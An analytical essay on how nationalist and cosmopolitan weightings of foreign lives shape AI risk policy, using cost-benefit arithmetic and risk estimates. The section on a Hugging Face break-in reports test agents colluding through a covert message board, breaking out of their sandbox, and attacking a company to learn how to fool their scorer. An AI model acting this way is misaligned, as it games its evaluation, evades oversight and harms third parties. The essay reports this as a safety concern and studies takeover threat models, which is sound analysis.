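# Where nationalist and cosmopolitan priorities on AI risk agree and where they split

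## What makes a view of AI risk nationalist or cosmopolitan?

Nationalist and cosmopolitan views of AI risk differ over how much weight a government should give foreigners' interests when deciding how to respond to dangerous AI. On the nationalist view, a government should give its own people's interests more weight than foreigners', whether by a little or a lot. On the cosmopolitan view, everyone's interests count equally, whatever their country. "Nationalist" is a neutral description here. Most governments are nationalist in this sense, and most of their citizens expect them to be.

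The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a capable person can, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which means one far beyond any person. Developers train such systems on vast amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply look up what a system will pursue. Misalignment is a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people want from it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them; at the extreme, it could end in human extinction. An AI race makes both more likely, because companies or countries hurrying to beat a rival have less time for precautions. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares the arrival of AGI to adding a new and more capable species of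 intelligence to the Earth, and describes a handful of very large private companies racing to build it.

These worries are less speculative than they were a few years ago. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

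### The foreign weight

One number captures most of the disagreement between the two views. Call it the foreign weight, w: how much a foreigner's welfare counts relative to a citizen's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Suppose a government is considering some measure. Let C be the total change in welfare that it expects for its own citizens, and F the total change that it expects for everyone else. The government values the measure at

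V = C + wF

and wants it if V is above zero. At w = 1 the government is cosmopolitan. At any lower value it is nationalist, and at w = 0 foreigners matter only as means, for instance as trading partners or as people who might retaliate.

Hardly anyone sets w at 0, since few people would accept a policy that saved each citizen a dollar and killed a thousand foreigners. Few want their own government to set it at 1 either. If an embassy has one seat left on the last flight out of a war zone, most people expect it to go to a citizen. States' behavior also suggests a value between 0 and 1, though less clearly. Rich countries give foreign aid but keep it well under 1% of national income, and the laws of war require armies to take some care to spare foreign civilians. Both practices also serve the states that follow them, so they don't prove that w is above 0.

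Even a small w can give foreigners a large total weight, because there are so many of them. The United States has about 340 million people and the rest of the world about 8 billion. If everyone on Earth died, an American government with a w of only 0.04 would therefore count the loss of foreigners as about as bad as the loss of Americans. For China, with 1.4 billion people, the two losses would be equal at a w of about 0.2. A government can thus be strongly nationalist, counting a foreigner at a tenth of a citizen, while foreigners still make up most of what it stands to lose from extinction.

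The number w simplifies in at least two ways. It treats all foreigners alike, though most governments care more about allies than about rivals. It also leaves out a separate quantity, enmity, which is how bad a government thinks it would be for a rival to build advanced AI first. Someone with a w of 1 can fear a rival's victory as much as a patriot does if they think it would be bad for everybody, including the rival's own people.

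A cosmopolitan may also want governments to look after their own citizens first. Parents look after their own children, and this probably works out better for children in general than making every adult equally responsible for every child. A cosmopolitan can defend national governments in the same way, as a sensible division of labour. Cosmopolitans and nationalists disagree when this division stops working, for example when one country's AI project endangers people who have no vote there. The cosmopolitan then thinks the government is no longer justified in putting its citizens first, while the nationalist thinks this priority never depended on the arrangement working well for everyone.

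### Future generations

A person can hold any view about how much foreigners count alongside any view about how much people not yet born count. Several texts on AI come close to the four most extreme combinations.

At the September 2025 National Conservatism conference, a yearly meeting of the American nationalist right, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, set out a vision centred on the interests of working Americans and warned that AI threatens the common man (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). The people he was concerned about are American and mostly alive today. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, told an audience at the same conference who "cherish our descendants" that superintelligence would ruin everything they valued (full text in Miller, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, 2025). Another talk there also appealed to the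 future, calling the family the most forward-looking institution in human history (Foundation for American Innovation, *Coming in for a Landing*, 2025).

A cosmopolitan can care equally about all 8 billion people now living and give little weight to anyone later. This view can support the conclusion that a few companies have no right to risk billions of lives without asking. It can also support building AI soon, because roughly 60 million people die each year and better medicine would save some of them. A cosmopolitan can instead count everyone and look very far ahead. *My position on "AI welfare"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a rough example. It argues that 10^20 of value in the near term matters very little compared with 10^60 in the far future, so safety from existential catastrophe should come before the short-term welfare of AI systems. The post is about digital minds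 and doesn't discuss nations, but its reasoning fits this view.

| | Mainly people alive now | Future generations count heavily too |
|---|---|---|
| **Own nation first** | Hawley on working Americans (Office of Senator Josh Hawley) | Miller on descendants, nation and faith |
| **Everyone equally** | No single text; a common position in arguments about AI ethics | *My position on "AI welfare"* (a loose fit) |

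The placements are based on what each text emphasises. Hawley presumably cares about Americans' grandchildren, but that would not show in a speech about jobs.

The choice of column can matter as much as the choice of row. Suppose the United States keeps a steady population of 340 million and people live about 80 years, which implies about 4.25 million births a year. In a little less than 1,900 years, the Americans now living and those born later would together outnumber everyone alive in the world today. An American nationalist with a w of 0 who looks 2,000 years ahead and counts each future American fully therefore has more to lose from extinction than a cosmopolitan who counts only the living, and may be the more cautious of the two. People may not actually weigh the distant future this way, and most government accounting does not.

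### A nationalist voice and a cosmopolitan one

Miller had an influential audience. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff, and JD Vance had risen to prominence partly through speeches at earlier conferences in the series. Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things that national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller covered survival first and briefly, putting the chance of extinction from superintelligence at well over 50%. Miller then said that many listeners find this danger too speculative or too distant, and spent most of the talk on what would follow even if humanity survived. Miller predicted that students would stop learning, no one would have a job, families would live on welfare, artificial companions would crowd out husbands and wives, and a machine would take the place of God.

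Miller's passage on work borrows the language of immigration. Miller told listeners who wanted strong borders against foreigners that they were ignoring an invasion by "alien intelligences" that would never assimilate and could copy themselves by the billion. Yet Miller wanted a global remedy, an immediate end to all ASI development under strict regulation and treaties, backed by a campaign to stigmatise anyone who tries to build it. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* quoted the harshest line, in which Miller called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Other speakers were milder. WORLD also quoted Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, who described a bright future that a tiny error could spoil.

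Miller answered the objection that China would build ASI if America did not by saying that the two countries are racing off a cliff. He argued that an American ASI would ruin what Americans value, and a Chinese one would ruin what the Chinese value and end the Communist Party's power, so each side has its own reason to stop. This argument doesn't require Americans to care about Chinese people, but it does require both governments to believe that whoever builds ASI will lose control of it. A government that thought it had, say, an 80% chance of keeping control would still be tempted to cheat, though Miller said that temptation would disappear. The other four harms also give countries less reason to sign a treaty than extinction does. A country worried only about its schools and marriages could address much of the harm through its own laws, whatever China did.

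The second example comes from LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk. At the end of 2024, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, asked in *evhub's Shortform* what the company should do differently. One commenter replied that Anthropic should say openly that the present path to AGI carries an unacceptable existential risk, and should call on policymakers to stop, delay or hinder it. The commenter also wanted Anthropic to take a "humanist/cosmopolitan stance", which meant ranking the risks that come from people having different values clearly below human extinction or complete disempowerment.

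The author is very probably Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. Habryka was among those who answered Hubinger. The list includes a complaint about non-disparagement agreements at Anthropic, which Habryka makes at greater length in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*.

The explanation for the ranking in evhub's thread is that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started their companies in large part because they feared that someone else would reach AGI first and impose the wrong values on the world. Rushing makes sense if AGI is a route to godlike power, but not if it is closer to a doomsday device, which destroys most of what matters whoever gets there first. So the fear of other people's values produces a good part of the danger to everyone. A later reply added that work against the misuse of AI tends to draw a company into conflicts where one side's gain is another's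 loss, while everybody can agree that extinction is bad.

There is some support for the historical claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given a similar account. According to Windows Central, he said Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with the power that AGI would bring. But this is one person's account of other people's motives. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that distrust led to the founding of one company, and the companies might be racing for money today regardless.

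In the comment, "cosmopolitan" means putting the dangers that everyone shares ahead of quarrels over who should win, which is not quite the same as having a w of 1. A government with a w of 0 could adopt those priorities if it believed that extinction was the most likely way for its own citizens to die, and one with a w of 1 could reject them if it thought that a worldwide tyranny built on AI was both more likely than extinction and nearly as bad.

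### Why language is weak evidence

The nationalist professor and the commenter who asked for cosmopolitanism want much the same policy. Part of the explanation is that Miller chose the talk's wording to suit a conservative audience. Miller's introduction to the published text says that stopping reckless AI development should be a human issue, not a partisan one, and describes the talk as an attempt to meet conservatives where they are. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives but objected that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community and would lead listeners to dismiss the people who knew most about the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work had no prospect of slowing development down. Their disagreement was about tactics, and the talk is weak evidence of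 what value of w Miller would pick.

Governments have stronger reasons than a conference speaker to choose their words for effect. A state that is behind in AI may speak of humanity's common future because a pause would give it time to catch up. A state that is ahead may speak of global safety because it expects to write the global rules. Conversely, a leader who worries about the whole world may present a treaty at home as a national victory. The same caution applies to American and Chinese official statements on AI. A government's choices are better evidence of its priorities, especially choices that leave its own citizens worse off and benefit foreigners with no likely return. Such choices are rare, and even they may bring a return that outsiders can't see.

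### The test

Motives are hard to read, so it is more useful to ask whether a government with w = 0 would still want a given measure. When w is 0, the term for foreigners drops out, and the government wants the measure if C is above zero. Such a measure has a national-interest case, meaning an argument that holds even when foreigners count for nothing.

Two details affect the test's result. C includes everything foreigners may do in response, so a government with no concern for foreigners can still want a treaty if the other side's compliance protects the government's own citizens, though it might refuse to take the same step alone. C also depends on the second question, about time, because a government that counts future citizens will give up more to prevent extinction than one that counts only present ones.

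A measure can pass the test and still be unacceptable to a cosmopolitan. A policy that made citizens slightly safer by making foreigners much less safe would pass at w = 0 and fail at w = 1. But if a measure passes at both w = 0 and w = 1, it passes at every value in between, because C + wF equals (1 − w)C + w(C + F), and a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive. People who agree on the effects of such a measure do not need to settle how much foreigners count.

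## Which AI dangers does every country have its own reason to prevent?

A government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to prevent any AI danger that would reach them. A harm is symmetric if it strikes every country about equally hard for its size, and selective if some countries or groups can escape it or even gain from it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names four core risks: loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule. The table below divides these further and runs roughly from harms that all countries would share to harms that only some would suffer. The last row is an exception because its winners and losers live in the same country.

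| Danger | Whom it harms | Can a country keep the harm abroad? | Do the two views agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | No | Yes, though not on how bad it is |
| Loss of control that people survive | Nearly everyone, perhaps unequally | Hardly | Yes |
| Accidental war between nuclear powers | Those fighting, then others through fallout, hunger and lost trade | Not if it is one of those fighting | Mostly |
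| Engineered pandemic | Every country, poor ones more | Partly, with vaccines and closed borders | Mostly |
| Cyberattack by a non-state group | Whomever the attackers choose | Sometimes | In part |
| Catastrophe that some countries survive | Countries without protection | Yes, with enough protection | Weakly |
| One country's lasting dominance | Everyone outside it | Yes, for the winner | Not in a country that expects to win |
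| A small group seizing power at home | Citizens first | No | Yes, but the people in office may not |

### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction is the easy case because no country could escape it. A measure that prevents it therefore passes the w = 0 test in every country, including the US and China, provided its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

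Humanity could also lose control and survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several versions of this from earlier work. AI systems might dominate people outright, leave them unable to get what they need, or make the decisions that determine humanity's future. The change could be gradual, as economies, cultures and states drift away from what people want until people can no longer influence them.

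A sudden AI takeover would threaten all countries about equally, as extinction would, since a system that has escaped its American developer has no obvious reason to treat Americans better than anyone else. A gradual takeover would affect countries less equally, at least at first. The countries that hand work over to AI first would probably get rich first, and their citizens might enjoy years of high income before noticing that their votes had little influence and their labour had little value. A nationalist government thinking about the next election could welcome those early stages, although a nationalist who looks a century ahead has the same reason to worry as a cosmopolitan.

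### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

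OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and turned it into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway to help the other agents.

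The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. People could still cut the agents off, so this was a failure of control but not a full loss of control. But OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. METR's team did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

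People can object to unsafe AI products without caring about foreigners. In August, the attorneys general of 15 American states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, complaining that its failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their own states (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

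The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might have had information about the test, not because it was American. But an American lab's agents mostly run on American servers and can most easily reach the lab's own suppliers and partners, so accidents like this seem more likely to start in the United States. An American government with a w of 0 therefore has a reason to demand better containment from American companies, whatever China does. So far, that reason rests only on one fairly small incident and the expectation of worse ones.

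### Whose control?

People who agree that "loss of control" is a danger may disagree about who should have control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and point out that it is always relative to someone. If a perfectly obedient American military AI disarmed China, China would have lost control even though the United States still had it.

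Dong Ting, writing for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, takes the objection further in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong asks why even survival cannot unite humanity if the threat is existential, and answers that defining AI risk has become a contest between states. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. On this view, a government that signs a declaration about loss of control is also competing to define what counts as control.

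An AI that neither its developer nor anyone else can correct would take control away from both the United States and China, so each can want to prevent it while disagreeing with the other about everything else. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made roughly this point in Shanghai in 2025. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him as saying that countries cooperate when their interests align, that all of them want to stop AI from taking over, and that any country that found a good way to do so would be very happy to share it.

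This answers the objection for the outcome, but less well for the remedies. A technique that stops a Chinese system from going rogue protects Americans, but it also gives the Chinese government a more dependable system to use against them. Hinton's prediction looks too optimistic for such techniques, but more plausible for ones that only detect a dangerous system or shut it down. A simpler possible answer to Dong's question is that many officials think the danger is unlikely or far off. Dong's evidence is mostly a description of how different countries talk, which fits both explanations.

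### War, pandemics and cyberattacks

AI could also help start a war that neither side wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Automated weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis, which could push governments to automate further, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find the idea attractive. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe that it would win. Or each could fear that the other's AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile launchers and leave it unable to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could locate them so reliably, because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures.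 But as Rendall and colleagues note, even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack.

Such a war would harm the United States and China at home. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American restraint in building powerful AI benefits the United States itself, because a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would probably do the country severe harm. This is in effect a w = 0 argument, since it gives no weight to harm to foreigners. The argument is weaker for wars that a country can fight at a distance. Drones let a government kill foreigners while risking few of its own soldiers, which counts as an improvement at w = 0.

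Terrorists and criminals could cause great harm with AI that works as its users intend. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any system goes rogue. If a small group used AI to engineer a pandemic, the disease would probably cross borders as Covid-19 did, so every government has a reason to keep terrorists in any country from getting such help. Rich countries could reduce their own losses by getting vaccines early, so the harm would be somewhat uneven.

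Cyberattacks are much more selective, because the attackers choose their targets. Some Russian-speaking ransomware gangs have written their software to skip computers set to Russian, and Moscow has mostly left such gangs alone. Apart from the risk of retaliation, a state with a w of 0 has little reason to police hackers who attack only foreigners.

### A catastrophe that some countries survive

The two views diverge further if some people can arrange to survive a catastrophe. On LessWrong, a software developer writing as YonatanK suspected that people who worry about AI were neglecting these "highly asymmetric" risks. YonatanK compared misaligned AI to the possibility that the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, would ignite the whole atmosphere, and successfully aligned AI to a bomb that works as intended, which its owners can then drop on a city. Once automation makes most workers unnecessary,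 a small group might have both the means and the motive to kill most other people, perhaps after vaccinating itself. This would not take superintelligence, and the survivors could then stop developing AI because they had no competitors left.

Mitchell_Porter, another LessWrong user, replied that a great power was pretty unlikely to depopulate the world in the national interest, because even leaders who can contemplate terrible actions don't generally want everyone else dead. Porter thought it a little more likely that a great power would permanently strip all other nations of advanced technology and leave them to live like peasants. Porter expected any such dominance to be brief, because the AI behind it would soon be making the decisions itself.

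Neither Porter nor YonatanK had much evidence, because what they were discussing has never happened. Porter is probably right about today's governments. But conquerors have usually wanted living subjects to tax and put to work, and that motive would weaken if machines did the work, the change YonatanK was worried about.

Suppose a catastrophe kills 90% of people outside the United States but only 10% of Americans, because vaccines and shelters protect the rest. That is 7.2 billion foreigners and 34 million Americans. If only people now living count, an American government that gives foreign lives no weight (w = 0) would consider this 90% less bad than extinction, while a cosmopolitan would consider it about 13% less bad. The w = 0 government might also prefer to spend its money on more American shelters rather than on preventing the catastrophe. If the shelters worked perfectly, its only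 reason to prevent the catastrophe would be to avoid side effects such as the collapse of trade.

Some measures against extinction would help here too. An AI that refuses to harm people in general won't help its owner kill most of them. YonatanK answered that competitors in a winner-take-all contest would avoid building in such limits while other approaches might still work. YonatanK still saw room for an alliance, since people who fear extinction and people who fear being killed by other humans could both want to stop AI early. Such an alliance should appeal to anyone who expects to be among the victims, but a country that expects to survive has much less reason to join.

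### Dominance abroad and seizure of power at home

Every country has its own reason to prevent another country's lasting dominance, but a country that expects to win also has a reason to seek such dominance itself, whether or not that would be right. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump expressing this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A cosmopolitan may prefer one winner to another, but also has to consider what happens to the losers.

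A country can still have a selfish reason not to seek dominance, because the attempt is risky. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. Barnett and Scher considered a project in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide. They rated the risks of loss of control, war and bad lock-in as high, and only the risk of misuse as low, since the project would keep the technology in few hands. These ratings are judgments, and their organisation, MIRI, is one of the more pessimistic in the field. A government that trusted its engineers more than Barnett and Scher do would have less reason to hold back.

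A small group could also use AI to seize power within one country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, and AI that did their jobs would remove this check. Barnett and Scher list such power grabs among the ways an American national project could fail. Porter considers whether company heads rather than governments might end up ruling through their AI systems.

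A power grab harms a country's own citizens first, so preventing it easily passes the w = 0 test. It may not require a treaty, since a country can divide control of its military AI among several institutions on its own. But the test relies on a government caring about its own citizens, and the officials in the best position to prevent a power grab may be the ones planning it.

### How bad is extinction?

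Two governments that agree a fully symmetric harm would be terrible can still disagree about how terrible. An American government that counts only people now living and gives foreigners' lives no weight (w = 0) would consider human extinction exactly as bad as a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans and nobody else. A cosmopolitan would consider extinction about 25 times worse than that disaster.

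If people born over the next 10,000 years also count, the nationalist and the cosmopolitan each have more than 100 times as much to lose, again assuming steady populations and 80-year lives. The cosmopolitan's loss is still about 25 times the nationalist's.

Nationalists often value their descendants, as Miller assumed of the audience at the National Conservatism conference. This matters most when they compare extinction with a disaster that their nation survives. Suppose a catastrophe kills 90% of Americans and the population then recovers steadily over 200 years. Extinction is 11% worse than this if only people now living count, but about 60 times worse if everyone born in the next 10,000 years counts too, even after allowing for the births lost during the recovery.

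The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future adds so much, in a paper condensed in Riley Harris's *Summary*. If the risk of extinction is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long anyway. With a constant 10% risk per century, the expected future is nine more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten, and the gain is one century whatever the constant risk. The gain is much larger if the danger is mostly in the near future, as many people who worry about AI believe. With a 10% risk this century and none for the next hundred centuries, removing the risk adds about ten centuries. The same reasoning applies to the future of a single nation.

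Nationalists may also think that outcomes such as permanent rule by a rival are nearly as bad as extinction. If what matters most is that the nation governs itself and keeps its language and faith, such rule destroys much of this even if everyone lives. A cosmopolitan would usually consider extinction much worse, because people under foreign rule can still have good lives and children.

Roussel and colleagues' model allows for this disagreement. They measure the harm of uncontrolled superintelligence against the benefit of winning the race safely, which they set at 1, and they let the harm exceed 1. Otherwise, they explain, the model would treat uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination by the rival. A patriot who fears conquest above all might put the harm at 1.5, and one thinking of distant descendants might put it at 100. Both would say that extinction is terrible,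 but the first would accept a far greater risk of it to avoid losing the race.

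## What is AI safety worth to a government that counts only its own citizens?

Even a government that agrees extinction would be terrible has to decide how much to pay to make it less likely. American agencies routinely make this kind of decision about smaller dangers, such as whether a crash barrier or a limit on factory smoke would save enough lives to justify its cost. Their usual calculation counts only Americans, so it is convenient for working out what AI safety is worth when w is 0.

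### The price of a small risk

American agencies start from what people will pay to be slightly safer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. In practice, the agencies estimate this value mainly from how much extra employers have to pay people to do dangerous jobs.

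The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

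Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more American spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. The paper is partly addressed to longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how the distant future goes. Many longtermists say that extinction would be so bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't act on this reasoning, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk.

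In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, leaving a 17% risk. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

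Two of these steps are questionable. Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers any outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including some in which most people survive, so it probably overstates the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley also assume that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else. That is reasonable for a rogue superintelligence but less so for a pandemic, in which a rich country could get vaccines first.

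Their proposed programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They add up the costs for a decade, get about $320 billion, and allow $400 billion to be safe. They then assume that the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing one in at least 1 of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. Each American's risk of death falls by five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, a value of $7 million per life (the low end of the transport department's range for 2021) and a discount of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is

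0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The benefits are about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who were already alive in 2025, so counting only those people leaves benefits of about $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs throughout. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which raises the benefits to more than five times the cost. If they also use the department's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

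AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the $320 billion. Most of the money is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley think the pandemic measures would be worth buying even if their only benefit were to make another Covid-19 less likely. The total is therefore good evidence that the United States underspends on catastrophes in general, but much weaker evidence that it underspends on AI safety.

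### An updated example

An AI safety measure that cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 statistical lives in a population of 340 million. At $14.2 million each, those lives would be worth $4.8 trillion, or roughly 15% of a year's American GDP. If the benefit arrived only after ten years and the government discounted it at 7% a year, it would still be worth about $2.5 trillion. If the government also used the health department's lowest value per life, the benefit would be worth about $1.1 trillion.

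The table repeats the calculation, without discounting, for a country of 10 million and for the world.

| Whose lives count | People | Statistical lives saved | Value at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country of 10 million | 10 million | 10,000 | $142 billion |
| The United States | 340 million | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
| The world | 8.3 billion | 8.3 million | $118 trillion |

An American government with a w of 0 ignores about 96% of the lives the measure would save. The American total is still large because the country has many people, and they are rich enough to pay a lot for safety. If the measure cost $400 billion, the United States would gain by paying for all of it, while the country of 10 million would lose by doing so and might hope that a larger country would pay. The smaller country would probably be poorer too, and governments of poorer countries generally put a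 lower value on a life. If its incomes and value per life were a fifth of American levels, its benefit would be only about $28 billion. The world total also depends on using the American value per life for everyone, which a cosmopolitan may find fair but few finance ministries would accept.

Safety can also cost much more than a research budget. Suppose the United States had to slow AI development to get the same 0.1 points, and this cost it 1% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $3.1 trillion. An American government with a w of 0 would still accept. It would refuse if the cost were 3% of GDP, or about $9.3 trillion. With a w of only 0.1, foreign lives would add about $11.3 trillion to the benefit, and the government would accept even this higher cost, provided the slowdown cost other countries little. So the two views agree on cheap measures and begin to disagree when safety costs a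 few per cent of national income.

### Why carbon went differently

Climate policy shows how much the case for a measure can weaken when a government counts only the benefits to its own country. The social cost of carbon is a government's estimate of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted harm anywhere in the world and put it at about $50. The first Trump administration counted only harm to the United States and got about $7 at the same discount rate, and about $1 at a higher one. The Biden administration went back to counting harm worldwide. As Shulman and Thornley point out, this choice changes the balance of costs and benefits for rules on power plants and vehicle fuel efficiency, and for joining climate agreements.

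Counting only domestic benefits cut the value of avoiding a tonne of carbon by a factor of about seven, from about $50 to $7. It cuts the value of avoiding extinction by a factor of about 25, since Americans make up only 4% of the world's population. Yet it weakens the case for AI safety less, because of the difference in costs. Many ways to avoid a tonne of emissions cost between $7 and $50, so they are worth funding only if foreigners count. Much less money has gone into preventing an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley put it at under $100 million a year worldwide, and although the figure has probably grown since, there should still be cheap ways to reduce the risk.

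This advantage would shrink as governments used up the cheap options. An American government with a w of 0 would stop spending when another dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety for Americans. A cosmopolitan government would pay up to about 25 times as much for the same reduction in risk. AI safety would then look a lot like climate policy.

### How large is the risk?

The figure of 0.1 points in the example is arbitrary. How much risk a government can remove depends partly on how much risk there is, and estimates of that differ enormously.

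Some of the highest recent estimates of AI takeover risk come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, Christiano said the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A few days earlier in Toronto, Christiano had described the risk over the next three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and people could do nothing to stop them. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die.

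Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did predict deaths. In September, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Professional forecasters tend to give far lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely it was that more than 10% of all people would die in an AI catastrophe within a five-year period. The median answer was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. AI has progressed rapidly, so the 1% is probably more relevant. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and says forecasts in this area "vary wildly".

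The next table shows how much removing one hundredth of each risk would be worth to the United States, at $14.2 million a life. It gives one value for a disaster that kills all Americans and another for one that kills a tenth of them.

| Estimate | Chance | Value if everyone died | Value if one in ten died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | $39 billion | $4 billion |
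| Forecasting Research Institute, by 2030, rapid progress | 1% | $480 billion | $48 billion |
| Christiano to Patel, within a year | 10% | $4.8 trillion | $480 billion |
| Christiano in Wells, within three years at full speed | 50% | $24 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

A $10 billion programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would fail in only one of these eight cases, the one with the lowest risk and the fewest deaths. A $400 billion programme with the same effect would fail in three. So a government can approve modest spending, but not very large spending, without deciding who is right about the risk.

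Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's have no data behind them and make a wild claim sound authoritative. This is a fair criticism of their precision. No AI system has ever killed billions of people, so there are no past cases to count, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the ones they use. They add that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different questions. But a lack of data doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, and the cheaper measures are justified as long as the risk exceeds some quite low level.

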